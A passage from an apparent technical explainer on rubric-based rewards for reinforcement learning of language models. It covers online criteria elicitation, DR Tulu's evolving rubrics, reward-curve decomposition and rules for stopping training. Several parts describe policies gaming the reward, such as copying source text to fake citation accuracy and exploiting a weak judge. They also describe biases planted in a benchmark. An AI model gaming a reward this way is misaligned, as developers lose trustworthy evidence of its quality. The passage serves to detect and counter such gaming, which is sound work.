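The method also keeps verdicts that are consistently wrong, so it would be blind to most of the biases planted in CHERRL.

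### Adding criteria during training

None of these methods can penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such faults during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria, which are added to the rubric for that update.

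Their theoretical argument treats the true reward as a weighted sum in which some criteria are missing. If **w**<sub>*I*</sub> contains the missing weights, *g<sub>U</sub>* is the update that the true reward would give and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the actual one, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\operatorname{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert\mathbf w_I\rVert_1$$

Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The argument doesn't cover cases where the new criterion or its weight is wrong.

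The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed, human-written rubrics. The evaluation rubrics were fixed and contained none of the new criteria, so the gain couldn't have come from changes to the test.

*DR Tulu* keeps two sets of criteria for each prompt. One comes from a web search before training and never changes. The other grows at every step, when a model reads the policy's latest answers and writes positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad habits. For example, a negative criterion can penalize copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. After each step, the method deletes criteria that give all responses the same verdict and keeps those whose scores vary most across responses.

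Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four benchmarks of long research answers. These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the benefit of changing the rubrics. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, though much of that probably went on the agent's long searches.

Deleting criteria on which all responses score the same saves money but can remove a safeguard. Once the policy stops copying, every response passes the criterion against copying, so the method deletes it. Copying can then return and persist until the model that writes the criteria detects it again. A developer could keep deleted criteria in an inactive list and periodically test them on a sample of responses.

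Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on one evaluator. For instance, if the policy's answers all become longer, a model that compares only those answers may stop flagging length as a fault. One version of the method by Rezaei and colleagues keeps a fixed reference point by comparing the policy's answers with answers from the untrained model.

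### Keeping scores comparable over time

Changing the weights doesn't disrupt GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt at the same step. But it makes the reward curve misleading. In the POW3R example with the fever rubric, suppose the policy meets C1 in 2% of its responses and each of the other criteria in half. Its average reward is 0.26 at the stated weights and 0.35 at the shifted ones, so the curve would rise by 0.09 without any change in the answers.

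A developer can separate the two effects. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be criterion *i*'s share of the weight and *p<sub>i</sub>* its pass rate, at an earlier time 0 and a later time 1. Then

$$R_1-R_0=\sum_i a_{i0}\,(p_{i1}-p_{i0})+\sum_i (a_{i1}-a_{i0})\,p_{i1}$$

The first sum is the change in the policy at the old weights, and the second is the effect of the new weights.

Index builders have the same problem whenever they revise a formula, which is why Ravallion compared the old and new Human Development Index on the same data. The equivalent in training is to grade saved answers from old checkpoints with the new rubric. This is necessary when criteria change, because the old log has no grades for a new criterion.

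A simpler approach is to keep one evaluation rubric, with fixed weights and a fixed judge version, for the whole run. Tyagi and colleagues adapt the weights during training but evaluate with the original ones, and *Rubric Dropout* and *RAR²* restore the full rubric for evaluation. If the evaluation has to change, the developer should grade several old checkpoints with both the old and new versions, so that the two score curves have some checkpoints in common.

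### When to stop, change the judge or change the rubric

It is best to write the rules before training starts, when nobody has a favourite checkpoint. The combination of signals usually points to the right action:

| Training reward | Stronger judges on the same criteria | Held-out criteria and judges without a rubric | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady or rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Stop, then fix the judge |
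| Rising | Rising | Falling | Stop, then fix the rubric |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Stop |

A single bad checkpoint isn't enough reason to stop training. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the 95% margin for the average change over 300 prompts is about ±2.3 points. The medical decline in *Rubric Dropout* was only a little larger than that, while the science decline was unmistakable. A reasonable rule is to stop when the stronger judge's score is below its best by more than the margin at two checkpoints in a row, and to keep the best checkpoint. That checkpoint's score is partly luck because it is the highest of many noisy scores, so the final evaluation needs fresh prompts. A developer without a stronger judge can stop when the self-internalization gap has clearly passed its peak.

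Before replacing the judge, the developer should check which criteria get wrong verdicts. If a few compound or vague criteria account for most of the errors, rewriting those criteria takes less work than replacing the judge. If the errors are spread widely, or the exploitation rate keeps rising, the judge is too weak for this policy. If the verdicts on identical answers keep changing, averaging several verdicts per answer may be enough.

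Training should then resume from a checkpoint before the gaming began, because GRPO can't discourage a shortcut that every response in a group contains.

If only the judges without a rubric find that answers have got worse, a better judge of the existing criteria won't help, because the rubric has no criterion for the fault. The developer should read the worse answers, write a criterion for the fault and test it on the policy's current responses. Adding a criterion can also let a response make up for failing an important one. Suppose C1 has a weight of 6 and the other four criteria add up to 5. Response A, which meets only C1, then beats response B, which meets only the other four. Adding a criterion worth 2 that B meets and A doesn't would put B ahead, unless the weight of C1 is raised above 7.
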